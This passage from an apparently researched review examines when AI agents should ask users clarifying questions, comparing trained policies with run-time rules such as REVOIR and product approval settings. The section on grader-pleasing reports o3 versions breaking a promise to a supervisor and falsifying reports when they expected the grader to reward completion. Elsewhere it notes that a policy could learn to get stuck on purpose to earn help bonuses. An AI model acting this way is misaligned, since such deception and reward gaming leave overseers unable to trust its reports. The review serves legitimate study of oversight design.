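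In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach to background tasks. They want non-urgent questions to stay quietly visible until the user returns, and urgent ones to be more prominent. They also point out that a user may have several agents, each with a reasonable question. Grouping the questions would interrupt the user less often but could delay an urgent decision.

A limit on questions makes timing even harder, because an agent with one question left has to decide whether to use it now or save it in case it needs to ask something later. Zhang and colleagues found, though, that agents limited to one to three questions kept 86% to 94% of the task score they earned with unlimited questions.

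### Scheduling checks in advance

Another approach is to work out before the task starts when the user should check the agent's progress. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise existing agents. Seven disliked having to check only at the end. When they noticed an error, they usually went back through the steps to find where it occurred, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

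The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the user's time. Suppose the user last confirmed step *i* and will next check at step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + *P*(no error) × *T*\*(*j*) + Σ_m *P*(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *T*\*(*m* − 1)]

Here *T*\* is the shortest expected time from a confirmed step to the end, and the sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*. In the model, one wrong step makes all later steps wrong. A program works backward from the end of the task, finding the best next check for each step.

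In a simplified example, a task has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and an error makes every later step wrong until the user corrects it. If the user checks only at the end, an average of 4.1 steps will be wrong on the first pass. If the user also checks after step 5, the average falls to 2.6. At 20 seconds per step, the extra check saves about 30 seconds of repeated work. It would save only about 5 seconds if each step had a 99% chance of success, so reliable agents need fewer checks.

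Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred these checks to a single one at the end.

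The comparison probably overstates the time saved in ordinary use. Every pair of runs in it contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had none. In those runs, the extra checks would only have taken time. The participants also had nothing else to do, so a check didn't interrupt other work.

Scheduled checks are designed to catch the agent's mistakes, not gaps in the user's request. They could reveal a wrong assumption about the quarters only if the manager noticed that a half-finished table started in July. Asking the manager directly would be more reliable.

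### What a reward for good timing would need

An agent that asks at action 2 gets the same outcome reward, 10, as one that builds the wrong report, asks, and starts again, because both end up with the right report. The reward therefore has to depend on the time taken as well. One way is to multiply it by 0.99 for every action. An agent that asks early and finishes in 20 actions then gets 8.2, while one that starts over and takes 36 actions gets 7.0.

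The penalty for interrupting also has to change with the circumstances. *PRISM* (2026) uses fixed penalties but acknowledges that a missed chance to help matters more near a deadline, and that an unnecessary offer matters less when the user is visibly stuck. Changing the penalties during a task is difficult because nobody knows how long the task will last. Berant and colleagues' method of showing the model a penalty might extend to this case. For example, training could give the agent a simulated manager's calendar and penalize questions more during meetings.

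Training can make an agent's timing worse if the reward leaves timing out. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained an agent that can use tools while a person is still speaking, with a reward that gave too little credit for acting early. The agent's answers became more accurate, but on one kind of task, the share of cases in which it started using a tool before the person finished fell from 100% to 21%.

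In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) trained timing directly for a related problem. They used GRPO to teach a model when to start software actions during conversations such as customer-support chats. Several moments can be equally good, so a language model that had seen the whole conversation marked a range of suitable turns for each action, and the reward could give credit for any turn in that range. They report better timing without a loss in the quality of the chosen actions. Similar ranges might work for questions. For example, a question about a date might be suitable at any time before the agent first uses that date.

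Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained a helper to decide when an agent doing simulated household tasks should get help from a stronger model. Success earns 1, and each request for help costs *r*. The helper should ask when

Δ*p* / Δ*M* > *r*

where Δ*p* is the increase in the chance of success and Δ*M* measures how many more requests the agent can expect to make by the end of the task. The formula counts later requests because getting help now can change whether the agent needs help again.

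Under a simple rule of calling for help whenever the task looked difficult, the stronger model got the agent past the difficult point, but the agent soon got stuck again and the cycle repeated. On the harder tasks, this rule succeeded 42.5% of the time with an average of one request per task. The trained helper succeeded 62.5% of the time, also with one request. Getting help at every step, or 7.8 times per task, raised success only to 67.5%. The exact figures are uncertain because the test included only 40 tasks.

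The closest experiment with real users involves a robot. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy that decides at each moment whether an exploring robot should continue or ask its supervisor for directions. The robot gains or loses 1 at each step depending on whether it explores new ground. If it asks and the supervisor's help leads to progress, it earns

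1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the additional area it explores, so useful help is worth between 6 and 11. If it asks and gets no reply, it loses 1 if it makes progress anyway and gains 1 if it stays stuck.

Twenty people supervised a real robot while also checking labels on photographs. The table compares the trained policy with a rule that asked for help whenever the robot stopped or made no progress for several seconds.

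| Version | Requests per session | Area explored | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests | – | 569 m² | 51.5 |
| Fixed rule | 17.0 | 596 m² | 43.8 |
| Trained policy | 10.7 | 678 m² | 39.5 |

People reported less work when the robot interrupted them than when it never did, because they didn't have to watch it as closely. The trained policy also explored more while making fewer requests for help. In simulation, it did better than a rule that used the same kind of predictions about when help would be useful, so learning to plan ahead seems to have improved its performance.

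Jiang et al. and Min et al. each trained a separate module to decide when to ask, so neither experiment is end-to-end learning, even in the loose sense. If one policy controlled both asking and exploring, it could also learn to get stuck in order to collect the robot's large reward bonus for useful help.

None of the three experiments trained an agent to time questions about a user's goal during a long task. In each, the goal was either clear or something the agent could not ask about. The closest result is from InfoPO, where the agent learned to ask its most informative questions in the first few turns.

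### The cost of learning from long runs

Learning the best moment to ask takes more data than learning whether to ask, because nearby moments often lead to similar results. If the MCP-Atlas scores for goal information were success rates for single runs, detecting the difference between 0.78 at 10% and 0.50 at 30% would take about 22 runs with each timing, by the earlier standard of twice the standard error. Detecting the difference between 0.50 at 30% and 0.44 at 50% would take about 550 runs with each timing, or 1,100 in total. At 45 minutes per run, about as long as Claude Code's longest turns in early 2026, those runs would take more than 800 hours of agent time.

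Long runs also make training less stable. In *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), rewards under GRPO collapsed on long tasks, as they did in the *Turn-PPO* experiments. Rewards for individual turns should help. *DeLoop* (2026) tested a similar approach on a different habit, training agents to stop repeating the same actions. Untrained agents got caught in loops in 57.3% of runs. A single reward for the whole run reduced this to 47.3%, while a penalty for each repeated action reduced it to 15.0%.

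A penalty works well for repeated actions because they are common and easy to detect. Good questions in the middle of a task are rare. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) added a small bonus whenever an agent asked for missing information or made a similar repair. This bonus taught the model something the task reward didn't in only 6.6% of groups of attempts. When the bonus required the agent to recover a hidden detail, the figure fell to 1.9%. In 36% of cases, the broader bonus mistakenly rewarded routine questions after the user's opening message.

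Min and colleagues avoided some of these problems by calling for help at random during one round of data collection. They then used the same data to calculate the best policy for any value of *r*, without running the agent again. A developer could do something similar for clarifying questions by saving an agent's progress at several points, inserting the user's answer at each one, and letting the agent finish from there. The agent could then learn when an answer matters even if it rarely asks for one. It would still have to learn to notice missing information, because in these runs it would get the answer whether or not it had noticed the gap.

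## Rules and scaffolds that decide at run time

A developer can have the program around an agent check for missing information before the agent acts, instead of training the agent to notice it. This idea is older than language models. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) cites a 1999 paper by Horvitz and Paek on using the value of information to choose a dialogue system's questions. Language models make this easier because they can list things a user might want, write questions about them, and simulate the user to predict the answers.

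### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues named their system REVOIR, for "Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning". When it answers ambiguous questions, it goes through these steps at each turn:

1. A language model lists up to five things the user might mean.
2. The model scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
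3. The model writes five possible questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it plays the user and writes a reply.
4. After each simulated reply, the program recalculates the weights. The model then drafts an answer and scores it against the possible meanings.
5. The model also drafts an answer from what it knows now and scores it in the same way.
6. If the best question leads to a higher average score than the current draft, after any penalties, the program asks it. Otherwise, it sends the draft.

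Suppose the model rates calendar quarters 7 and fiscal quarters 3, so the weights are 70% and 30%. If a correct report scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, sending the calendar report now has an expected score of 0.7. If the model first asks "Fiscal or calendar?", it drafts the correct report for whichever reply it simulates, so asking has an expected score of 1 minus the penalty *c*. REVOIR therefore asks the question when *c* is below 0.3.

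When the user can correct the answer, REVOIR adds this to the value of acting now:

(1 − largest weight) × (expected score after a correction − cost of the correction)

If a correction reduces the value of the result by *k*, sending the calendar report is now worth 0.7 + 0.3(1 − *k*), or 1 − 0.3*k*. REVOIR therefore asks only if *c* is below 0.3*k*, which matches the exact calculation for a manager who catches every mistake. But the formula always assumes that users catch every mistake, because it uses the model's estimated chance of having misread the user as the chance of a correction. As a result, REVOIR would ask too little when a wrong report looks like a right one.

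These steps require a lot of computation. Five questions and five possible meanings lead to 25 simulated replies, each followed by a new draft and new scores. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used four to eight times as many tokens as an ordinary ReAct agent, which writes a sentence of reasoning before each action.

REVOIR saved the user some effort but hardly improved the answers. The ordinary agent scored 0.541 for correctness and asked 3.8 questions per conversation. REVOIR scored 0.537 with 1.9 questions and 0.553 with 5.6. The same model scored 0.495 when it never asked and 0.619 when it could see the reference answer. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR had a clearer lead in correctness over the ordinary agents.

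### Two questions instead of ten

REVOIR did much better on ADAPT, a benchmark in which a simulated household robot prepares meals for people with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or drinks served first. All the agents used Llama-3.1-70B. "Familiar" people are those whose preferences the researchers used in training or as examples.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions per task, new people |
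|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary agent (ReAct) | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained with STaR-GATE | 34.1% | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Trained with Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with example preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With example preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the better of the two trained agents and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The result for new people is more informative, because for familiar people the examples included preferences of the person REVOIR was serving.

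REVOIR's lead probably doesn't come only from good questions, since an agent that asked 22 questions did worse than REVOIR with two. The examples also showed REVOIR what people in this benchmark tend to want. REVOIR finished asking before it planned the meal, while the other agents mixed questions with actions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider this a disadvantage for REVOIR, but it may also have helped by giving the planner a summary of the person's preferences at the start. They didn't test a version that planned the same way without asking, so it's hard to tell how much the two questions contributed.

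REVOIR's performance depended heavily on how it represented its beliefs. The results in the table come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference, such as non-dairy milk. Another version assigned weights to complete lists of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no more than the ordinary agent. Both versions decided whether to ask by comparing the same two values, so how well the rule worked depended on the beliefs it used.

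### What the trained rivals learned

Maithili Patel and colleagues introduced Reflection-DPO in the same 2025 paper as ADAPT. A teacher that can see the person's preferences shows the agent what it should have done. The agent then works out which question would have led it to do that. If the reply makes the teacher's action more likely, training teaches the agent to prefer asking that question. The training has no penalty for asking, so it isn't surprising that the agent asked nearly ten questions per task.

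Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also adapted Reflection-DPO to ambiguous questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. The trained agent scored 0.45, below the 0.495 that the untrained model got by answering immediately. They suspect that the training favored questions that made a terse reference answer more likely, which may not be the ones that lead to a good answer. The training set was also small, with at most 2,669 pairs of responses.

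These experiments show that REVOIR can beat agents trained to imitate a teacher or their own best conversations. They don't compare it with agents trained by reinforcement learning over whole conversations with a penalty for each question. In the household tests, only REVOIR took the penalty for asking questions into account, although that penalty was set very low.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

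Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps a model notice more ambiguity by running an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agent at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They found a similar pattern with other reasoning models, and suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether to ask.

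This fits the earlier finding that training on complete problems can make a model worse at handling missing facts, since reasoning models are trained mostly on such problems. Reasoning could still help if a developer instructed or trained the model to spend part of it on what the user might mean, which is roughly what REVOIR forces a model to do.

With Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR saved effort by relying on the user's corrections, but at least one other model adapted without REVOIR. Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 already seldom asked questions, and they almost stopped asking when their prompt mentioned that the user could correct them.

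Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided asking in another way, by giving more than one answer. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than those of every method that could ask questions. The scoring favored this approach because it didn't penalize length. Still, listing several answers can be sensible when each is short. An agent could send the manager both versions of a sales figure, though two complete reports might be more annoying than one question.

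Another weakness of the evidence about corrections is that the simulated user may be stricter than real users. Nine people judged whether they would have accepted the answers in these conversations, and they agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore be satisfied sooner, or let more mistakes through.

### Rules with a list of possible answers

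Dong and colleagues use a simpler version of the same calculation. The language model gives a probability for each thing the user might want, and questions are limited to yes-or-no or multiple choice, so the program can account for every possible reply. They tested the method on the guessing games described earlier, on predicting which of three flights a traveler would choose, and on shopping requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt".

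The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question penalty. In the mixed guessing game, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. The rule's main advantage is that it needs no new tuning when the penalty changes. The alternatives asked a fixed number of questions, used a confidence threshold, or let a prompted model decide, so the comparison again didn't include a trained policy.

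The guessing games had 100 animals and 15 diseases to choose from, but a request for a report doesn't come with a list of possible meanings. A multiple-choice question can also leave out the right answer, such as the 13-week retail quarter.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* gets its list of needed details from the agent's tools. A tool for phone calls, for example, needs a contact and a number. If someone asks the agent to call "Alex from work" and only one Alex in the contacts has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask anything. If a detail could have several values, the program treats them as equally likely and estimates how much a question would raise the probability of the best tool call. It subtracts from that estimate a penalty that grows each time the agent asks about the same detail.

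On requests with missing details, this system covered 7% to 39% more of what the user wanted than rival methods and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. But it treats the possible meanings of a request as equally likely, which can make a question look too valuable. Suppose the right report is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. The system would give calendar and fiscal quarters 50% each and value asking which one the user means at 5. If one of them were actually 70% likely, asking would be worth only 3. The score also treats every wrong tool call as equally bad, whether the agent phones the wrong Alex or sends the wrong report to the board.

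### A second agent that looks for gaps

All these rules calculate what a question is worth. A developer can instead make asking someone's job. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, had one agent explore and edit code while a second agent watched its progress for signs of missing information. They tested this arrangement on software bug reports with details removed. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the study, gives these results:

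| Arrangement | Bugs fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bugs fixed, Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 54.8% | not given |
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Separate agent to detect gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full bug reports | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Sonnet 4.5, letting a single agent ask questions recovered less than half of the loss from the missing details, and adding a second agent recovered most of the rest. Both agents used the same model, so the model already had much of the ability to recognize missing details. An agent fixing a bug may not use that ability unless prompted.

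The two-agent version also chose sensibly when to ask. Sonnet 4.5 asked about 68.8% of the bugs, averaging 3.1 questions each. It fixed 66% of those, and the published figures imply that it would have fixed about 44% without asking. It fixed 76.9% of the bugs it didn't ask about, almost the same as the 77.6% that the version without questions fixed, so it missed little by not asking.

The timing of the questions also improved. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, when it had probably already committed to an approach. With the second agent watching, that share fell to about 15%. This is better evidence about mid-task questions than REVOIR provides, because REVOIR isn't designed to mix questions freely with work.

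However, a scaffold doesn't determine how many questions the user gets. In the same two-agent arrangement, Kimi K2.6 asked questions about 87% of the bugs and averaged 8.7 questions, yet fixed no more bugs than Sonnet 4.5 did. Switching models alone could more than triple the total number of questions. The study used only shortened bug reports, so it can't show how often the second agent would ask about complete ones.

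The method in *CONTRA* filters many possible questions and seems to choose them better. With a limit of five questions, it identified the necessary ones more accurately than *Ask or Assume?* and two other methods on each of four models. It also did better than the Claude Code and OpenHands harnesses running the same model. These scores measure the choice and timing of questions, not whether the finished code was better.

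### Training a small model to fit the scaffold

Run-time programs and trained policies can work together. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the surrounding program calls a small "clarifier" model after each tool call, and the clarifier decides whether to ask the user something. Like CLARITI, the clarifier is a separate trained module, but it can ask during the work. Its reward for a question is

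*R* = (1/*L*) [ log *P*(*g* | history, question, reply) − log *P*(*g* | history) ]

Here *g* is a written description of what the user wants, *L* is its length in tokens, and *P* is the probability the clarifier assigns to it. Staying silent scores 0. A question scores less than 0 if the exchange makes the true goal look less likely, which discourages useless questions without a separate penalty. But the score doesn't discourage questions that help only slightly, even when the user is busy.

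The researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier on retail customer service and tested it on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. The table averages the results across the two kinds of task, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent.

| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Times it asked per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
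| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but with full instructions | 18.0% | 0 |

Training on information gain made the clarifier more helpful with fewer questions. Training on ratings led it to ask questions that looked good but didn't help with unfamiliar airline tasks, where the success rate fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. The gains are small in absolute terms because this agent failed most tasks even with full instructions, and they were measured on only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, though, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the stronger agents tended to benefit more.

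The same researchers think the agent or an outside controller should decide whether a question is allowed and worth the user's time and call the trained clarifier only when needed. They also suggest training the agent and the clarifier together, which they didn't try.

### Putting the rule into the weights

A run-time rule can also serve as a reward. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* used its measure of uncertainty to weight rewards in GRPO training. On When2Call, which tests whether a model uses tools and asks for more information at the right times, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The trained models no longer need the rule to run, but this is end-to-end learning only in a loose sense, because the reward relied on a human definition of what makes a request uncertain.

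A developer could also train a model to imitate REVOIR, by running REVOIR on thousands of simulated conversations and recording when it asked and what. The trained model could decide without simulating 25 replies each time, but it would copy REVOIR's mistakes, such as ignoring two questions that are useful only together. Reinforcement learning on complete conversations might then correct some of these mistakes, starting from a model that already asks questions.

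The self-play method of Berant and colleagues is close to this, since their model learns to imitate the choices a program found to work best. That program has an advantage over REVOIR because its training data lists each query's possible meanings and their correct answers, while REVOIR has to guess both. The method's success suggests that even a fairly small model can learn some of what the explicit calculation provides.

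Alternatively, a developer can keep the rule fixed and train the estimates it uses. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studied the related decision of when a small model should hand its work to a larger one. The small model does so when its estimated chance of success, learned from earlier attempts, falls below a threshold. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from using imperfect estimates is limited by how far they are from the true probabilities. The worst case is a model that greatly overestimates its chance of success, because it keeps work it should hand over. The proof doesn't cover questions to users, but the same weakness affects REVOIR, whose weights come from a language model's estimates of what fits the conversation.

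### How a fair comparison would work

None of these experiments compares a run-time rule with a policy trained by multi-turn reinforcement learning, using the same model and tasks for both. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* comes closest because it uses the same measure in a run-time rule and in training, but it tests the rule on one benchmark and the trained models on another.

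A fair test would give both approaches the same base model, simulated users and penalty for questions, and would measure how much computation each one uses. Training takes a lot of computation once, while REVOIR runs simulations at every decision, so which approach uses less overall depends on how many requests the agent will handle. The researchers could then change the penalty, or make some mistakes ten times as serious, without retraining. A rule should adjust immediately, but a trained policy would adjust only if it had learned to respond to such changes in its prompt, as Berant and colleagues' assistant did for penalties.

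The test should also include long tasks and questions that are useful only in combination. A trained policy could do better on these because its reward can reflect everything that happens after a question, while REVOIR and the rule from Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead.

In REVOIR, the same language model lists the possible meanings, estimates how likely they are, writes the questions, simulates the replies and scores the results, so even if the rule won, that wouldn't show that good questions can come from outside the model's weights. If the model leaves fiscal quarters off its list of meanings, every simulated manager will want the calendar report, and the program will calculate, correctly given that list, that asking has no value.

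## The argument for a protocol outside the weights, premise by premise

REVOIR runs outside the weights but relies on the model for every estimate. Some people want a firmer separation, though their published arguments are mostly about permissions and tool calls, not clarifying questions. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that without explicit protocols a model must improvise message formats, permissions and error recovery whenever it acts. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for mission-critical engineering in which authority rests with a validated reference and the language model "makes no consequential decision".

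Trinh and colleagues, by contrast, think training can teach an agent the judgment it needs to ask good questions. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes a much broader case for learning over built-in human knowledge.

The argument for protocols has three premises:

1. The fact that would settle an underspecified request is in the user's head, so training can't supply it.
2. A trained policy asks with some frequency, but some actions need a guarantee.
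3. Users should decide when an agent may go on without asking, and training gives that decision to the developer.

The conclusion is that rules outside the weights must govern when an agent asks.

### The missing fact is in the user's head

An agent can't learn from training on other people's requests which quarters this manager means today. But it can learn how to get facts it doesn't have, as M R and colleagues' model did. Medical students likewise learn to ask where it hurts before they meet their patients. The premise therefore shows that an agent has to interact with the user, but not that a rule has to start the interaction.

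A rule doesn't contain the missing fact either. Code that prompts the user for dates before every report works because a programmer expected dates to be ambiguous. It won't help if "sales" could mean orders or payments received. In *GURU*, language models still translate people's requests into the system's internal language. If one translated "last quarter" as July to September, later checks could confirm that the report covered those months without revealing that the manager wanted different ones.

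Some missing facts don't exist yet, as with the baker's logo. The agent then needs to show drafts, but either a rule or a trained policy could prompt it to do that too.

### Some actions need a guarantee

If an agent checks with someone before 99% of its irreversible actions, about ten in every thousand go ahead unchecked. Anthropic recognizes this problem in its documentation for Claude Code. A user can tell Claude not to publish code before a review, and a second model will block attempts to publish it early. But Claude Code may lose that instruction when it condenses a long conversation. For a "hard guarantee", Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching actions in every mode.

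Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how much an agent must ask to stay safe. Their agent makes *T* decisions in a row. Each time, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ_t be the probability that an action at step *t* avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout and its own:

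*R*_T = Π_t μ_t(mentor's action) − Π_t μ_t(agent's action)

The agent never observes μ_t, so it can learn only by asking. What it learns carries over to similar situations. If two situations are a distance *d* apart, taking the mentor's action for one while in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* × *d*, for some constant *L*.

Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that asking only occasionally isn't enough in general. If the share of decisions on which an agent asks shrinks toward zero, its expected regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

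The proof divides situations into many unrelated kinds, so the agent learns nothing about one kind from an answer about another. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation, and the mentor has told it what to do in 1,000 of them. In the other 9,000, it guesses between two actions and makes about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 0.001% chance of causing none.

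This theorem applies to every algorithm, so it gives no reason to prefer protocols over training. A hand-written rule that rarely asks fails in the same worst case as a trained policy that rarely asks.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that the agent's regret and its rate of asking can both approach zero when the mentor's behavior is learnable. The agent must know a family of policies that includes the mentor's and isn't too complex. Specifically, the family must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of decisions the family can produce.

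Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of candidates that disagree with the answers. Before taking an action, it also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. This novelty test is a fixed rule, but the agent learns how to act from the mentor, so the guarantee comes from combining a protocol with learning.

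The share of decisions that require a question may fall slowly, however. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on that share over *T* decisions shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million decisions, the bound falls by a factor of 10 when *n* is 1 but only 1.4 when *n* is 10. The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. And the paper leaves open whether a similar result holds for an agent that gets one attempt at a task where irreversible actions change the situations it faces next.

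### When a model learns to please its grader

The frequencies developers measure in testing may not hold elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who want honesty and an automatic grader that rewards finishing tasks whatever the consequences. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

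The copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They could keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

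The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also measured coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 tests. On average, these choices followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely as training went on, though the evidence was mixed on some tests.

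Højmark and colleagues didn't test clarifying questions, and safety-trained models may behave differently. But a model like the late version might ask carefully in tests where it expects a reward for questions, and guess where it expects a reward for finished work. A rule that the manager must approve every report before it goes out would apply in both cases.

However, the rule applies only to actions it matches, and Anthropic warns that in one configuration, called Code Mode, Claude can run shell commands in forms that the user's rules don't match. Even if a rule catches every report, it guarantees only that someone approves the report, which may still cover the wrong quarters.

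### Who decides that the agent may go on unasked

Suppose training has taught an agent to ask only when it expects the answer to save more than five minutes of work. The manager never agreed to that limit and can't look it up or change it. Companies have a similar concern. OpenAI writes in its account of running its coding agent, Codex, that security teams need ways to govern what agents can access and when a human must approve an action.

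A developer can give some of this control back by training a model to respond to a stated penalty for each question, as Berant and colleagues did. The user still has to trust the model to respond as intended, whereas a program enforces a setting directly.

But vendors write protocols too. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in "auto mode", in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews Claude's actions. Auto mode also encourages Claude to carry on instead of pausing to clarify the request, except when the user's prompt depends on Claude asking questions. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and the user can't change those numbers. Anthropic made all these choices outside the weights of the model doing the work.

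The user can at least see the mode and leave it by pressing two keys, and an administrator can turn it off for a whole organization. Protocols therefore make it easier for users to take control, but don't give control to users who never change the defaults.

Frequent requests for approval can also weaken the user's control. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guidelines for model behavior, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could lead them to confirm everything automatically. In a sample of internal Codex use from March 2026, OpenAI's reviewer model approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent can work freely. Someone who agreed with the reviewer model would refuse about one request in 110, and might well stop reading the requests. Experienced Claude Code users also tend to stop approving each action. A model that has learned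 to ask less often about trivial actions could therefore make the remaining approvals more meaningful.

### The argument that agents can learn to ask

The opposing argument also has three premises: developers can write a reward that favors worthwhile questions, training finds a policy that earns that reward, and the resulting skill transfers to new people and tasks.

Developers can write such a reward, for example by subtracting a penalty for each question from the value of the result. Choosing the numbers is hard because people differ in how much they mind interruptions and may not yet know what result they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective measures of success, like mathematics, but can't settle which tradeoffs to make between values. Someone has to choose those tradeoffs, so the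 dispute over authority applies to rewards as well.

Training has found policies that ask useful questions, but often with considerable help beyond an outcome reward. Another problem, raised by Højmark and colleagues, is that a model that does what its developers intend earns the same reward as one that tries to please the grader whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Training on more tasks may not separate them, because a model that predicts the grader well can do well on those tasks too.

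The evidence on transfer is mixed. The gains from training on HiL-Bench carried over between kinds of task, but training with a plain role-playing simulator didn't increase how much people liked an assistant. OpenAI cautions more generally that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use, and that a model may learn the right behavior for unintended reasons.

### Sutton's case against built-in knowledge

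Sutton argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that take advantage of more computation. Building in human knowledge can bring quicker gains, but computation keeps getting cheaper. He therefore recommends building in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves.

The history of learned questioning partly fits this account. Language models don't need the hand-written slots and actions that NJFun needed. OpenAI describes a similar change in how models handle difficult calculations. Its guidelines once advised models to show their work before answering, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

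Sutton's argument also counts against hand-built rewards. CLARITI's six categories of bug information and SpeakRL's rubric for good questions both contain human ideas about what to ask. These ideas might speed up training now but hold back a larger model that could discover better ones.

However, cheaper computation doesn't reduce the time a manager spends answering each question. It allows more conversations with simulated users, who can differ from real ones in important ways. The argument also doesn't clearly favor trained weights over run-time methods, since REVOIR, a run-time method, also uses extra computation in place of detailed rules about what to ask. Even if learning produces the best questions, it doesn't determine who should be allowed to approve an email to the board.

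### What products do now

Commercial agents already combine trained judgment with outside rules.

| Feature | What leads to a question or pause | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's question tool | Claude calls the tool | The model, if the settings allow it |
| Claude Code's plan mode | A plan is ready for approval | The program |
| Claude Code's ask rules | An action matches a rule | The program |
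| Codex's approval policy | An action crosses a set boundary | The program, sometimes with a second model as reviewer |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | A wrong assumption could cost more than a question | The model, which OpenAI trains to follow the guidelines |

Claude writes the questions and suggested answers for its question tool. It can ask up to four questions at a time, with two to four options each, and the task pauses until the user replies. According to Anthropic, developers who build on the tool can't add their own questions. Some settings prevent Claude from using the tool. For example, a mode for unattended work blocks it even when the user's other rules permit it, so a model can't ask questions there, however well it has learned to.

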